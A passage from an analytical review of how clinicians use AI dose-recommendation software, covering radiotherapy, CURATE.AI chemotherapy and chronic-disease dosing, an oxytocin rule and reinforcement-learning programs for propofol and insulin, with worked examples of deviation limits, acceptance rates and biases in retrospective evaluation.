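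About three quarters of the liver changes lowered the dose, while about three quarters of the lung changes raised it. The researchers concluded that clinicians were mainly trying to reduce complications in the liver and control tumours in the lung. But the tumour control probability (TCP) curve for the liver is flat, mostly because too few treatments failed to show how control depends on dose. A flat curve would lead clinicians to lower the dose even if the tumours needed the radiation.

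Niraula and colleagues found no evidence of over-reliance on the model, but their experiment was not designed to detect it. They did not deliberately include any bad recommendations, and nobody knew which of the model's own recommendations were bad. When Sivaraman and colleagues gave clinicians poor advice on simulated sepsis cases, some clinicians followed it.

### The fraction of the gap closed

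The correlations do not reveal how far clinicians moved. If every clinician went exactly 10% of the way towards the model's dose, the correlation between the change and the gap would be a perfect 1, just as it would be if they all went the whole way. A more direct measure is the fraction of the gap closed:

$$w=\frac{\text{final dose}-h}{m-h}$$

A value of 0 means that the clinician kept the original dose, and 1 means that the clinician adopted the model's.

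Psychologists call the share of the gap people close between their own estimate and an adviser's the "weight of advice". They have used this measure for decades, mostly with volunteers estimating quantities such as distances or prices. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 data sets with 17,296 participants. People closed 32% of the gap when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found averages in the same range in a forecasting task, with 38% and 41% for two AI advisers and 44% for a human expert.

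The 2025 radiotherapy paper does not report this fraction, but the preprint lists all three doses for cases in which clinicians left a remark. These six show what the measure can and can't do:

| Case | h (Gy) | m (Gy) | Second dose (Gy) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung patient 8 | 2 | 3 | 2.2 | 20% |
| Liver patient 1 | 10 | 6.8 | 7 | 94% |
| Liver patient 6 | 7 | 4.2 | 4 | 107% |
| Lung patient 4 | 2 | 2.9 | 4 | 222% |
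| Liver patient 4 | 10 | 9.6 | 3 | 1,750% |
| Liver patient 5 | 10 | 9.1 | 11 | −111% |

In the first case, the clinician moved 0.2 Gy toward the model's dose, which was 1 Gy away, so w is 20%. In the last case, the clinician moved away from the model's dose. These cases are not a representative sample of the 144, because most clinicians wrote few remarks or none.

The average of the six is 347%, which describes none of these clinicians well. It comes almost entirely from liver patient 4, where the gap was only 0.4 Gy and the clinician cut the dose by 7 Gy. The recommendation had little influence on this cut, which the clinician made after noticing on the graph that complications rose steeply with the dose for little gain in tumour control.

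Researchers usually handle such cases by excluding small gaps and limiting the fraction to between 0 and 1, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* did. That may be harmless in a forecasting task, but it would be misleading here. With that limit alone, liver patient 4 would count as full acceptance of the model's dose, even though the clinician chose less than a third of it. A dosing study should report such overshoots separately, because they may be the most dangerous changes.

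An average can also combine clinicians who change their doses with those who don't, and describe neither group. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension investments, people who changed their portfolios closed 51% of the gap on average, but the average for all participants was 41% because 77 people changed nothing. In the radiotherapy experiment, 43% of the lung doses did not change. If clinicians closed half the gap whenever they changed a dose, the overall average would be about 29%.

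### From the fraction to a deviation limit

Before-and-after data could help a designer choose a deviation limit, b. Suppose a clinician proposes 2 Gy per fraction, the model's dose is 3 Gy, and clinicians close 40% of a gap on average. Without a limit, the expected final dose is 2.4 Gy. A designer might conclude that a limit of 0.4 Gy would cost nothing, since clinicians stop there anyway. But this is only true if they accept the limited recommendation in full:

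| | Recommended dose | Gap closed | Final dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3 Gy | 40% | 2.4 Gy |
| Limit of 0.4 Gy, full acceptance | 2.4 Gy | 100% | 2.4 Gy |
| Limit of 0.4 Gy, same habit as before | 2.4 Gy | 40% | 2.16 Gy |

In the last row, the software limits the change in dose, and the clinician then makes the change smaller still. The dose rises by 0.16 Gy per fraction instead of 0.4, or 1.6 Gy instead of 4 over the last ten fractions. If the benefit is proportional to the change in dose, a trial would need about six times as many patients to detect it.

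For safety, the designer should assume that w is 1, meaning that the clinician adopts the whole recommendation. Some clinicians nearly do, as with liver patient 1, and a limit of 1 Gy then allows a change of 1 Gy even if the average clinician would move only 0.4 Gy. The average fraction should be used to predict the benefit in a trial, but using it to set the limit would give the least protection to patients whose clinicians trust the model most.

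The calculation also assumes that clinicians close the same fraction of a small gap as of a large one, and the evidence on this is mixed. In the six experiments in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015), people closed a smaller fraction when the advice was very close to their own estimate or very far from it. When it was very close, they often kept their original number. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on personalised AI advice, people with a larger gap moved further, but the fraction they closed did not appear to depend on the size of the gap.

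If clinicians behave like the people in the 2015 experiments, a tight limit could remove most of the software's effect, because every recommendation would be close enough to ignore. It could also make clinicians overconfident. Schultze and colleagues found that close advice made people more confident in their estimates even when they did not change them. That is normally reasonable, because agreement between independent opinions is evidence that they are right. But a limited recommendation is close to the clinician's dose by design, so its closeness is no evidence that the dose is right.

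The same limit in grays would not suit both cancers. A limit of 0.5 Gy would allow the 0.2 Gy change to lung patient 8 but block most of the 3 Gy cut to liver patient 1. A hospital could set a separate limit for each cancer that covers, say, 90% of the changes its clinicians made. The journal published the clinicians' doses, so anyone can try this on all 144 evaluations. However, such a limit would only reflect what clinicians are willing to do. If they are too cautious, or if a flat TCP curve has misled them, the limit will be based on the same mistake.

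Niraula and colleagues did not impose a limit, so we can't tell from their data how clinicians would respond to one. To find out, researchers could randomly assign clinicians to see either the model's full dose or a limited version for the same patients, and include some deliberately bad recommendations in both groups.

The software's designers would also have to decide whether the limit applies to the clinician's second entry. For lung patient 4, a resident proposed 2 Gy, saw a recommendation of 2.9 Gy, and then chose 4 Gy, the highest dose the software allowed. The resident asked why the software did not go higher, since its graph seemed to favour more radiation. A 0.5 Gy limit on the recommendation would have lowered it to 2.5 Gy, but the resident would still have seen the graph and could still have entered 4 Gy.

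## Software that chooses inside a range set by the clinician: chemotherapy and oxytocin

Researchers tested the sepsis optimiser and ARCliDS only on past cases. CURATE.AI, a dosing program from the National University of Singapore, has helped doctors choose doses for patients under treatment. The doctor sets a lowest and a highest dose, and the program recommends a dose between them, so the doctor never has to propose a single dose, h. A newer design for oxytocin, a drug given during labour, also starts from a range but leaves the exact dose to the doctor.

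### A curve fitted to one patient

Most dosing software learns from other patients. CURATE.AI uses only the patient's own doses and responses. As *Artificial intelligence applications in oxaliplatin-based chemotherapy for colon cancer*, a 2026 review, explains, its developers started from a neural-network study and reduced the findings to a quadratic curve:

$$y=c_0+c_1d+c_2d^2$$

Here d is the dose and y is the response, such as the percentage change over one treatment cycle in a tumour marker, a substance in the blood that tends to rise as a cancer grows. Because a quadratic curve can bend, it can describe a drug that works better up to a certain dose and worse beyond it.

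The curve has three unknown coefficients, so the program needs responses to at least three different doses. Suppose a patient takes 50%, 75% and 100% of the standard dose in three successive cycles, and the marker changes by −4%, −14% and −16%. With x = (d − 75)/25, the curve through these points is

$$y=4x^2-6x-14$$

The curve's lowest point is at x = 0.75, where the dose is about 94% and the predicted change is −16.25%. The program would recommend that dose, then add the next cycle's result and fit the curve again.

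A curve with three coefficients passes exactly through three points, so the fit gives no sign of how noisy the readings are. A small change in one reading can move the best dose a long way. This table varies only the reading at the 75% dose:

| Marker change at 75% | Lowest point of the curve | Best dose between 50% and 100% |
|---|---|---|
| −16% | 88% | 88% |
| −14% | 94% | 94% |
| −11% | 150% | 100% |
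| −9% | None (the curve bends the other way) | 100% |

An error of three percentage points in one blood test would move the lowest point from 94% of the standard dose to 150%. The permitted range stops the program from recommending the higher dose.

Time can also distort the curve, because one patient can't take three doses at once. Suppose the dose makes no difference but the tumour is becoming resistant. If the patient takes 100%, then 75%, then 50%, and the marker changes by −15%, −8% and +1%, the highest dose will look best on the curve because it came first. Repeating the first dose later would help to distinguish resistance from an effect of the dose, but it would take another cycle.

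Calibration takes longer with more drugs. A quadratic for two drugs, including their interaction, has six coefficients, and one for three drugs has ten. Fitting six coefficients requires at least six measurements, so with one measurement per three-week cycle, two drugs would take at least 18 weeks.

### The range is where side effects enter

Tan, Teo and colleagues (2021) set out the rules for a trial in patients with solid tumours in *Personalised, Rational, Efficacy-Driven Cancer Drug Dosing via an Artificial Intelligence SystEm (PRECISE)*. The general range was 50 to 100% of the standard dose, and the doctor could narrow it for each patient. After certain severe side effects, the next recommendation had to be lower. If the program could not find a suitable dose in the range, it made no recommendation and the doctor followed normal practice. The doctor could also reject a recommendation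 or choose a dose outside the range.

The curve predicts only the tumour marker, so side effects influence the recommendation only through the limits the doctor sets. In the example, suppose the patient develops severe diarrhoea and the doctor lowers the top of the range to 80%. The program would now recommend 80%, with a predicted change in the marker of −15.0% instead of −16.25%. A much gentler dose may be well worth losing about one percentage point of marker response, but the program would not have recommended it if the doctor had not lowered the limit.

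The upper limit also determines which mistakes the program can correct. Tan and colleagues cite a suggestion that conventional dosing may give 30 to 75% of cancer patients too little. A program that can't exceed the standard dose can't correct that underdosing.

### One patient with a rare blood cancer

Blasiak, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized dose selection for the first Waldenström macroglobulinemia patient*, followed an 80-year-old man for two years. Waldenström macroglobulinaemia is a blood cancer whose cells release large amounts of an antibody called IgM. He took ibrutinib, which has a standard dose of 420 mg a day, and the program chose doses meant to lower his IgM or keep it steady, whichever the doctors wanted. The range was again 50 to 100% of the standard dose, measured over a four-week cycle, and the doctors could change the range at each dosing decision.

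For the first cycle, the doctors considered only one dose appropriate, so the range contained only that dose. The program recommended calibration doses for the next two cycles. In cycle 9 the patient caught COVID-19 and stopped treatment. The doctors chose the next two doses without the program, and the researchers left all three cycles out of the curve. In cycle 12 he had nosebleeds, which limited the range again.

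From cycle 14 onwards, the recommendation mostly matched the highest dose that the doctors thought he could tolerate, so their upper limit largely determined the dose. The curve was nearly flat at high doses, so a somewhat lower dose would have made little difference to IgM. But a program that selects the dose with the best predicted response will go to the edge of the range for even a slight gain. A doctor who sees the whole curve can decide that the gain isn't worth the side effects, and Blasiak and colleagues suggest using the curve to discuss that choice with patients.

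The doctors considered the program relevant in 23 of 26 cycles and accepted its recommendation in 22 of those. They refused it in cycle 25. The program had issued a single recommendation for two cycles, and in the meantime the doctors had raised their estimate of the dose the patient could tolerate. They refused because that limit was outdated, which doesn't necessarily mean they disagreed with the curve.

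Over the two years, the recommended doses totaled 22.3% less than the standard dose and 11.6% less than the highest dose the doctors thought tolerable. Since the recommendations mostly matched that highest dose from cycle 14 onward, most of the 11.6% reduction must have come from earlier cycles. Blasiak and colleagues estimate that the lower doses saved $7,811 in drug costs, while ten extra blood tests cost $217.

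The patient's anaemia improved markedly, with haemoglobin rising from 6.5 to between 10 and 11 g/dl. His IgM fell by only 5.5 g/l (11.4%) in two years, which counts as stable disease. By the end, the program's typical error in predicting the change over one cycle was 2.2 g/l, which is large compared with that total fall. IgM also varied widely within cycles. It once fell to 43.6% below the starting level and returned almost to its previous level within a week, so the day of the blood test could change the curve. Results from one patient cannot show whether the full dose would have worked better.

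### Ten patients with solid tumours

The trial that Tan and colleagues had planned treated ten patients with advanced cancer at two Singapore hospitals, and its results appeared in *npj Precision Oncology* in 2025. All ten took capecitabine, a chemotherapy tablet. According to the 2026 review, six took it with oxaliplatin, three took it with irinotecan and one took it alone. The program adjusted only the capecitabine dose, between cycles. It used the tumour marker CEA for nine patients and CA125 for the tenth.

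The program needed four or five pairs of doses and responses to draw a patient's first curve. At one pair per three-week cycle, that takes 12 to 15 weeks, a long time for someone with advanced cancer. Three patients' responses gave curves the program could use, and it made 11 recommendations for them. Tan and colleagues had decided in advance that a randomised trial would be clearly feasible if the program worked for more than 70% of patients, and possibly feasible with a modified design if it worked for 10 to 70%. If only these three patients count as successes, the result falls well within the 10 to 70% range.

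NUS Medicine's *Right patient, right dose, right time* (2025) reports that some patients received doses about 20% lower on average. The permitted range makes this less impressive, because a program that picked doses at random between 50% and 100% of the standard would give 25% less on average. The reduction would be beneficial if the tumours responded as well as they would have on the full dose, but there was no control group to show this. The trial collected data on tumour response and side effects only as exploratory outcomes, with no plan to analyse them statistically.

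In Borfitz (2025), *AI Platform Could Aid Precision Dosing for Multiple Conditions*, Ho described larger randomised trials as the next step. The group has reported individual successes, including a man with prostate cancer who resumed an active life after a 50% dose reduction. Such cases are a reason to run the trials, but developers tend to say more about patients who did well.

### What "97% accepted" measures

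Doctors in the solid-tumour trial accepted 35 of 36 recommendations (97.2%). In an earlier abstract, presented at the 2022 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), the group reported interim figures for 40 dosing decisions. Doctors considered a recommendation in 27 of them and accepted it in 26, which is 96% of the recommendations they considered but only 65% of all dosing decisions.

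The interim and final figures are consistent. The trial continued after the conference, until September 2022. If the final count includes the earlier 27 recommendations, doctors accepted all nine of the later ones, and the total still contains only one refusal. The 97% therefore corresponds to the earlier 96% and also leaves out decisions in which the program played no part. The interim figures listed 13 such decisions. If they remained excluded, the completed trial had at least 49 dosing decisions, and doctors followed a recommendation in at most 71% of them.

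The 97% is an acceptance rate because its denominator is the number of recommendations. The 65% measures how often the program contributed to the dose at all, which a hospital would also want to know. Publishing only the first figure is risky because doctors could accept a recommendation, reject it or declare it irrelevant, for example because of a fixed treatment schedule. If a doctor receives ten recommendations, dislikes three and declares two of those irrelevant, the acceptance rate is seven out of the remaining eight, or 88%, although the doctor followed only 70% of the advice.

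Only 11 of the 36 recommendations came from a fitted curve. The other 25 were presumably calibration doses, which the program chose to measure how the patient responded, not to find the best dose. Accepting those showed that doctors were willing to follow an experimental schedule, not that they thought the doses were best for the patient. They also accepted all 11 curve-based doses, but those went to only three patients.

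The permitted range makes refusals unlikely, however well or badly the program chooses. Suppose a doctor has 80% of the standard dose in mind, would accept anything within ten percentage points of it, and sets the range at 70 to 90%. This doctor will accept every recommendation, even from a program that picks doses at random. The doctors in the trial were also unusual users. Borfitz reports that all three were investigators in the study, and that the researchers attributed part of the high acceptance to the doctors' role in choosing the data and the limits.

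A simple control could separate the influence of the range from that of the curve. With an ethics committee's approval, the program could recommend the midpoint of the doctor's range for some decisions without the doctor knowing. If doctors accepted 97% of those doses too, the acceptance rate would mostly reflect the range.

An accepted recommendation is not always the final dose. In the Waldenström case, the doctors changed the dose partway through four cycles. One of these was the cycle in which they refused the recommendation, so the other three apparently count as acceptances.

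### Hypertension and diabetes: too few dose changes to draw a curve

In *Preliminary insights into artificial intelligence guided dosing in hypertension and diabetes*, Sumner, Motani and colleagues (2026) tried CURATE.AI on outpatients at a Singapore hospital in 2022 and 2023. The dose range came from standard guidelines for each drug, not from the patient's own doctor. The researchers wanted 40 patients but recruited 18. Thirteen completed the study, but only three reached the phase in which the program recommended doses.

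The main obstacle was that most patients were stable, so their doctors had little reason to change the dose. The program needed responses to three doses and often had only one or two. Doctors were also reluctant to change a working prescription more often than they usually would, and tablets come in only a few strengths. Changes to other medicines could mean restarting the calibration.

One of the three patients, a man with diabetes, had data for only one measure of long-term blood sugar, and his curve produced no usable recommendation. For the other two, the program's doses and the physicians' were:

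| Visit | Amlodipine, program | Amlodipine, physician | Premixed insulin, program | Premixed insulin, physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 mg | 7.5 mg | 36–38 units | 34 units |
| 2 | 7.5 mg | 7.5 mg | 36–38 units | 34 units |
| 3 | 7.5 mg | 7.5 mg | 36–38 units | 34 units |
| 4 | 7.5 mg | 7.5 mg | 36–38 units | 38 units |

The physicians and the program agreed at five of eight visits, but the physicians saw the program's recommendation before they prescribed, so their doses were not independent of it. The insulin dose may have risen to 38 units at the last visit because of the program or because of the patient's glucose.

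The perfect agreement on amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, also depends on how the researchers chose the program's answer. They fitted the curve to four versions of the patient's blood-pressure data and took the most common result. At the last three visits, one version gave 10 mg. The two that consistently gave 7.5 mg both included the same home readings, so their results were hardly independent. For the insulin patient, two glucose measures gave 36 and 38 units, while the long-term measure gave no recommendation because its curve never reached the target.

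Sumner and colleagues suggest recruiting newly diagnosed patients, whose doses change more often. This would make calibration easier, but it would also limit the program to a period when doctors already adjust doses often. A trial would therefore have to show that the program finds a good dose sooner than doctors do.

### Oxytocin: the software picks a part of the range

Oxytocin makes the womb contract. It can speed up labour, and it reduces bleeding after the birth, which is a leading cause of maternal death. Too much during labour can cause contractions so frequent that the baby gets too little oxygen. Zhu, Qiu and Zhou (2026), in *Optimizing Real-Time Oxytocin Administration to Prevent Postpartum Hemorrhage*, propose dividing the decision between doctor and software as follows:

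1. The doctor sets an acceptable range for the next short period, such as 2 to 8 milliunits a minute, and a threshold within it, such as 4.
2. The software recommends either the part below 4 or the part from 4 upwards.
3. The doctor picks the exact dose within that part, such as 6.

When the period ends, the doctor sets a new range. If there is no clinical reason to choose a particular threshold, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the median of the patient's dose range.

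The software does not predict the best dose directly. It learns a switching rate, which describes how readily the dose should cross the threshold at each moment:

$$\lambda=\exp\left(\eta_1+\eta_2\,\text{BMI}+\eta_3\frac{\text{dilation}}{10}+\eta_4\frac{\text{time}}{20}\right)$$

BMI is the woman's body mass index, dilation is how far the cervix has opened, and time is measured from the last crossing. The four η values define the rule, and the researchers looked for the values that would lead to the least bleeding.

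They did this by reweighting old records, as in other retrospective evaluations. The weight of each past labour is the probability of its sequence of crossings under the new rule, divided by the probability of that sequence under past practice. The exact rate at which doctors used to cross the threshold is unknown, so the Bayesian part of the method averages over many values that fit the records. A search program then tries different η values to find the one that gives the lowest weighted blood loss.

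This method spares the researchers from modelling how labour progresses or how oxytocin affects bleeding. It remains valid even if unrecorded traits influence both, as long as those traits did not also influence the dosing in ways the records miss. That condition could easily fail. If a midwife raises the dose because the contractions feel weak, and weak contractions lead to more bleeding, the higher dose will look harmful in the records.

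Zhu and colleagues used the records of 1,000 women from five hospitals, whose estimated blood loss averaged 321 ml. They estimate that their rule would have reduced this average to between 115 and 150 ml, depending on the threshold, a fall of 53 to 64%. An alternative Bayesian method gave 254 to 285 ml on the same records. These estimates are all retrospective. Zhu and colleagues did not treat anyone with the system, although they consider it technically feasible to build the rule into infusion pumps.

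### The estimated benefit is probably not real

The published coefficients show a strange pattern. These are the values for a threshold of 4 milliunits a minute:

| | Past practice | New rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (η₁) | −2.622 | −1.822 | 0.800 |
| BMI (η₂) | 0.390 | 1.189 | 0.799 |
| Dilation (η₃) | −0.466 | 0.333 | 0.799 |
| Time since last crossing (η₄) | 0.382 | 1.181 | 0.799 |

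With thresholds of 0 and 2, all four differences are again 0.80. With a threshold of 6 they are all about 0.95, and with 8 they range from 0.97 to 1.00. Four separate influences on labour would not all differ from past practice by the same amount. The most likely explanation is that the search could move each coefficient only so far from past practice and reached the upper limit every time.

If so, the size of the search range produced the clinical findings. The coefficient for dilation is positive only because 0.8 is larger than 0.466, but Zhu and colleagues interpret it as a need for more frequent adjustment as labour advances.

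The formula for the estimate could explain why the search kept going up. It adds up the weighted blood losses and divides by the number of women, not by the sum of the weights. Suppose ten women each have a ten-hour labour and each lose 300 ml, whatever the dose. Past practice crosses the threshold 0.05 times an hour on average. In six labours the dose never crosses it, in three it crosses once, and in one it crosses twice. The formula then gives these estimates:

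| Switching rate of the new rule | Average weight | Estimated blood loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 an hour | 1.00 | 300 ml |
| 0.2 an hour | 0.76 | 228 ml |
| 0.5 an hour | 0.15 | 45 ml |

The estimate falls because a rule with frequent crossings makes these labours improbable, which shrinks their weights. In a very large set of records, a few labours with many crossings would get enormous weights and bring the average back up. A small set may not include those labours, and a search for the lowest estimate will favour rules whose heavily weighted labours are missing. Dividing by the sum of the weights, a common remedy, gives 300 ml in every row.

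Zhu and colleagues also tested the method on simulated patients. In two of the four settings, each crossing reduced the loss, at least on average, so a method biased towards frequent crossings would do well there.

Even if the estimate were right, the rule would have another limitation, because its formula has no term for the current dose. A high switching rate therefore pushes a high dose down as strongly as it pushes a low dose up. For a woman who has not yet received oxytocin, a high rate means an earlier start. After that, it means only more frequent changes, which is odd for a system intended to spare staff frequent manual adjustments.

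### Who picks the exact dose

CURATE.AI picks the dose and the doctor can refuse it, whereas in the oxytocin design the doctor picks the dose. A doctor who has set a range of 2 to 8 and a threshold of 4 can respond to a recommendation of "upper part" with either 4 or 8. Both doses follow the recommendation, though one is twice the other, so an acceptance rate would be a poor measure of how far the software had influenced the dose.

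Leaving the exact dose to the doctor lets them respond to a danger that the software has missed, such as a worrying change in the baby's heartbeat. It also makes the benefit harder to predict. The oxytocin estimate depends on doctors choosing doses within each part much as they did in the old records. If they respond to an unfamiliar system by always choosing the lowest dose in the recommended part, the estimate no longer applies.

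A doctor who confirms a single insulin dose similarly makes the final decision, but without a range set beforehand. Such a range can protect the patient even when the doctor is too busy to examine the recommendation.

### When the best dose lies outside the range

The permitted range does not have to be symmetrical around the doctor's intended dose. If that dose is 90% of the standard and the range is 50 to 100%, the software can raise it by only 10 percentage points but lower it by 40. This suits a drug whose main danger is toxicity, but would be a poor way to treat an infection that kills quickly if the dose is too low.

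Typing errors also affect a range differently from a deviation limit. Suppose a doctor means to allow 500 to 750 mg but types 7,500 for the upper limit. If the model's dose is 650 mg, the patient still gets 650 mg. The mistyped range is dangerous only if the model's dose is also too high, but then the range offers almost no protection. With a deviation limit, a tenfold error in h forces a bad recommendation even when the model is right.

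If the lowest point of the curve is outside the range, the software can recommend the dose at the nearest limit or make no recommendation. A dose at the limit may be a reasonable compromise, but the doctor needs to know that the range restricted it, because a recommendation of 100% could mean either that the curve is lowest there or that it was still falling. Repeated recommendations at the upper limit, as in the Waldenström case, are a reason for the doctor to reconsider the range.

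A calculated "best" dose outside the clinician's range is not, on its own, a reason to widen the range. The patient has never taken a dose outside it, so the program has to extend the curve beyond its data. In the first example, an error of three percentage points in one marker reading was enough to produce a "best" dose of 150%. A doctor who wants to test a higher dose would do better to raise the limit slightly, check for side effects and fit the curve again.

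In the oxytocin design, the range can make the software irrelevant in a less obvious way. If the doctor allows 5 to 8 milliunits a minute and leaves the threshold at 4, the part of the range below the threshold is empty. The software can still recommend that part, but the doctor then has no acceptable dose to pick.

### A narrow range leaves little to learn from

CURATE.AI can learn only from doses the patient takes, so the doctor's range also limits its data. Suppose the doctor narrows the range from 50–100% to 80–100%, and the three calibration doses become 80%, 90% and 100%. The gap between doses falls from 25 points to 10. The uncertainty in the curve's bend is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so it becomes about six times as large (25²/10² = 6.25). To make up for this by repeating measurements, the program would need about 39 times as many.

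If the doctor sets a cautious range, it protects the patient from a bad recommendation but also makes the recommendations worse. The hypertension and diabetes pilot shows the extreme case, in which the dose never changes and the program has no variation to fit.

A wider range also means that some calibration doses will be worse for the patient than the dose the doctor would have chosen. This is easier to accept when a blood test quickly shows the result and the treatment will last for years. In the solid-tumour trial, patients with advanced cancer spent 12 to 15 weeks on calibration, and most of them apparently never received a dose based on a finished curve. A designer could shorten calibration by starting from a curve typical of similar patients and adjusting it to the patient's own results, as Bayesian dosing software does. The program would then depend on population data, and its developers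 regard independence from such data as one of its main advantages.

The oxytocin software divides doses more coarsely. When the threshold is 4 milliunits a minute, it treats 4 and 8 as the same treatment, so it could not learn which is better from more records of this kind. A second threshold would create three dose ranges to compare, but with fewer women in each.

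## Limits measured from past practice or from a known safe dose: anaesthesia and insulin simulations

A deviation limit around the clinician's proposal, or a permitted range, requires input from the treating clinician before the software runs. Two other designs take their reference dose from elsewhere. One, tried in anaesthesia and intensive care, keeps the software close to what clinicians did in old records. The other, tried mainly with insulin, starts from a dose believed to be safe and allows a wider range of doses as results come in. Nearly all the evidence for these designs comes from old records or simulated patients.

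### Why learning from records overrates rare doses

Reinforcement learning estimates a value, Q, for each dose a and patient condition x. This is the total reward that should follow if the software gives that dose now and the best available doses afterwards. Training moves each estimate towards

$$R+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(x',a')$$

where R is the immediate reward, x′ is the patient's next condition and γ is the weight on the future.

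Choosing the highest estimated value favours doses whose value is overestimated, just as the sepsis optimiser favoured doses whose risk its classifier underestimated. The problem is worse for rarely used doses. Suppose two infusion rates of an anaesthetic both have a true value of 10. The records contain 400 uses of the lower rate and four of the higher, and single results typically vary by 5 points. The estimate will typically be off by 0.25 for the lower rate and 2.5 for the higher. The larger of the two estimates then averages about 11. This overestimate of about 1 point also inflates the estimates for earlier moments in the operation.

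A program that learns from records can't try the higher rate, get worse results than it predicted and lower its estimate, as a program learning on live patients would. If nobody in the records received a dose, the program's estimate of that dose's value is entirely extrapolated.

### Two restraints on a propofol program

Propofol is an anaesthetic that doctors infuse continuously during surgery. In *Towards Real-World Applications of Personalized Anesthesia Using Policy Constraint Q Learning* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a program learned propofol infusion rates from the records of 1,293 brain and nerve operations at a Chinese hospital. The program has two restraints, one on its estimated values and one on its doses.

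The restraint on values is an existing method called conservative Q-learning. It adds this penalty to the training error:

$$\alpha\left[\log\sum_a e^{Q(x,a)}-Q(x,a_{\text{recorded}})\right]$$

Suppose the program estimates a value of 5 for the dose the anaesthetist gave, 5 for a second dose and 8 for a dose that isn't in the records. The bracket is then 3.1, and it falls to 1.1 if the estimate of 8 falls to 5. Training therefore lowers high estimates for doses without records, and α sets how strongly.

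The restraint on doses, called a policy constraint, uses two more models. One, F, predicts the patient's next condition after a given dose. The other, G, works backwards from two successive conditions to the dose that the anaesthetist probably gave. In its simplest form, the constraint penalises a dose a by

$$\Phi(x,a)=|G(x,F(x,a))-a|$$

For example, for a dose of 6 mg per kilogram an hour, F predicts that blood pressure will fall from 90 to 80. G infers a dose of 5 from that fall, so the penalty is 1. The program then searches for doses with a high estimated value and a low penalty. There is no fixed b, so a high enough estimated value can outweigh any penalty.

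Cai and colleagues considered the simple form too strict because it could keep the program from finding better doses, so they replaced it with a looser comparison inside the networks. The formula they printed for this contains the same term twice, presumably a misprint, so as written it does not measure any distance.

### What the propofol study estimated

The program's average dose was 3.72 mg/kg/h, which was 0.20 mg/kg/h (5%) lower than the anaesthetists' average of 3.92. According to the paper, two experienced anaesthetists may differ by 1 mg/kg/h on the same operation, five times the difference between the program and the anaesthetists.

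They estimated the total reward by training a separate model on the records, and measured how far each program's doses were from the recorded ones:

| | Estimated total reward | Average difference from recorded dose |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetists | 59.1 | – |
| Program with neither restraint | 43.3 | 79% |
| Conservative Q-learning only | 66.6 | 8.9% |
| With the policy constraint added | 73.1 | 7.9% |

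Some restraint is clearly necessary, but conservative Q-learning alone accounts for nearly all of the similarity to the anaesthetists' dosing. Adding the policy constraint reduced the difference by only one percentage point.

The two columns also favour opposite behaviour. In the last column the anaesthetist's dose counts as the best one, so a program that copied it exactly would score 0% there but show no gain in the first column. It is also easy to stay close to the anaesthetist's dose in this test, because the program had access to the earlier doses. A program that repeated the previous minute's rate would probably do well too.

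The reward has three problems. It depends on blood pressure and dose, not on how deeply the patient is anaesthetised, so the study can't show that 3.72 mg/kg/h would keep patients unconscious. The target blood pressure is the patient's average over the whole operation, which nobody knows until the operation is over, yet the program receives it as an input from the start. The researchers also wanted to discourage high doses mainly when blood pressure was near its target, but their formula multiplies the dose by the distance from the target, so the penalty is zero at the target and grows with distance from it.

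No patient received the program's doses, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that it needs clinical testing.

### A penalty on insulin, not on disagreement

*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents GLUCOSE, a program that recommends hourly insulin doses on the first day after heart surgery. The program earns a reward of 0.2 for each hour that blood glucose stays between 140 and 180 mg/dl, and loses up to 1 for dangerous levels. It also loses 0.001 times the square of the dose. This last penalty discourages large doses but does not limit how far they may move from the clinician's dose.

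Suppose a doctor proposes 8 units. The penalty in GLUCOSE is 0.064 at 8 units and 0.004 at 2 units. A penalty of the same strength on distance from the doctor's dose would be zero at 8 units and 0.036 at 2. The reference dose in GLUCOSE is in effect zero, so the penalty pulls every recommendation down, whatever dose the doctor proposed. This makes sense as a precaution against low glucose, which can kill quickly, but it does not protect a patient whose doctor has a good reason for a large dose.

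GLUCOSE also uses conservative Q-learning, and it never recommends more than 10 units an hour. The researchers lowered any recorded dose above that limit, about 2% of the total, to 10 units an hour. A patient who received 15 units therefore appears in the data as having received 10, which could make 10 units look stronger than they are.

Even with these restraints, the program sometimes recommended doses far from the doctors' own. In the 10% of cases where they disagreed most, doctors gave an average of 5.9 units and the program recommended 1.8. At the hospitals used for external validation, the figures were 6.7 and 1.6. The lower doses may have been right, since glucose in these cases averaged about 140, at the bottom of the target range. But a personal deviation limit of 2 units would not have allowed such large cuts.

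In the internal test, the estimated return was 0.0 for the program and −1.29 for the doctors. However, the researchers had trained 200 models and picked the one that did best on those same test patients. On external patients, the program's advantage shrank from 1.29 to 0.39.

Desman and colleagues also asked two endocrinologists to choose doses for 20 past patients, knowing what had happened to them later. In the internal test, the program's doses differed from the endocrinologists' by an average of 0.90 units an hour, while the treating doctors' doses differed by 1.97. In external validation the differences were closer, at 1.90 and 2.24. Two other specialists, who did not know which doses came from the program, rated its regimens at least as safe and effective as those of the clinicians in the study. These comparisons are better evidence than an estimated return because they don't depend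 on the model's own predictions, but they still measure expert opinion about 20 patients, none of whom received the program's doses.

GLUCOSE groups its data by the hour, which may also confuse cause and effect. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, examined real insulin infusions and found that doctors typically raised the rate 14 minutes after a high glucose reading. If both events fall in the same hour, the high reading can look like a result of the insulin. This happened to more than 70% of the pairs of high readings and rate increases.

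Frost and colleagues then trained programs on simulated diabetes patients and tested them on others. With data grouped into four-hour blocks, every program, including one that used conservative Q-learning, did worse than the simulated clinician it had learned from. For programs trained on grouped data, retrospective evaluation had predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than they achieved. The simulation timed decisions at random, which real doctors don't do, and did not test one-hour blocks. It still shows that a program held close to past practice can perform worse than past practice.

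### Close on average, far apart for the sickest patients

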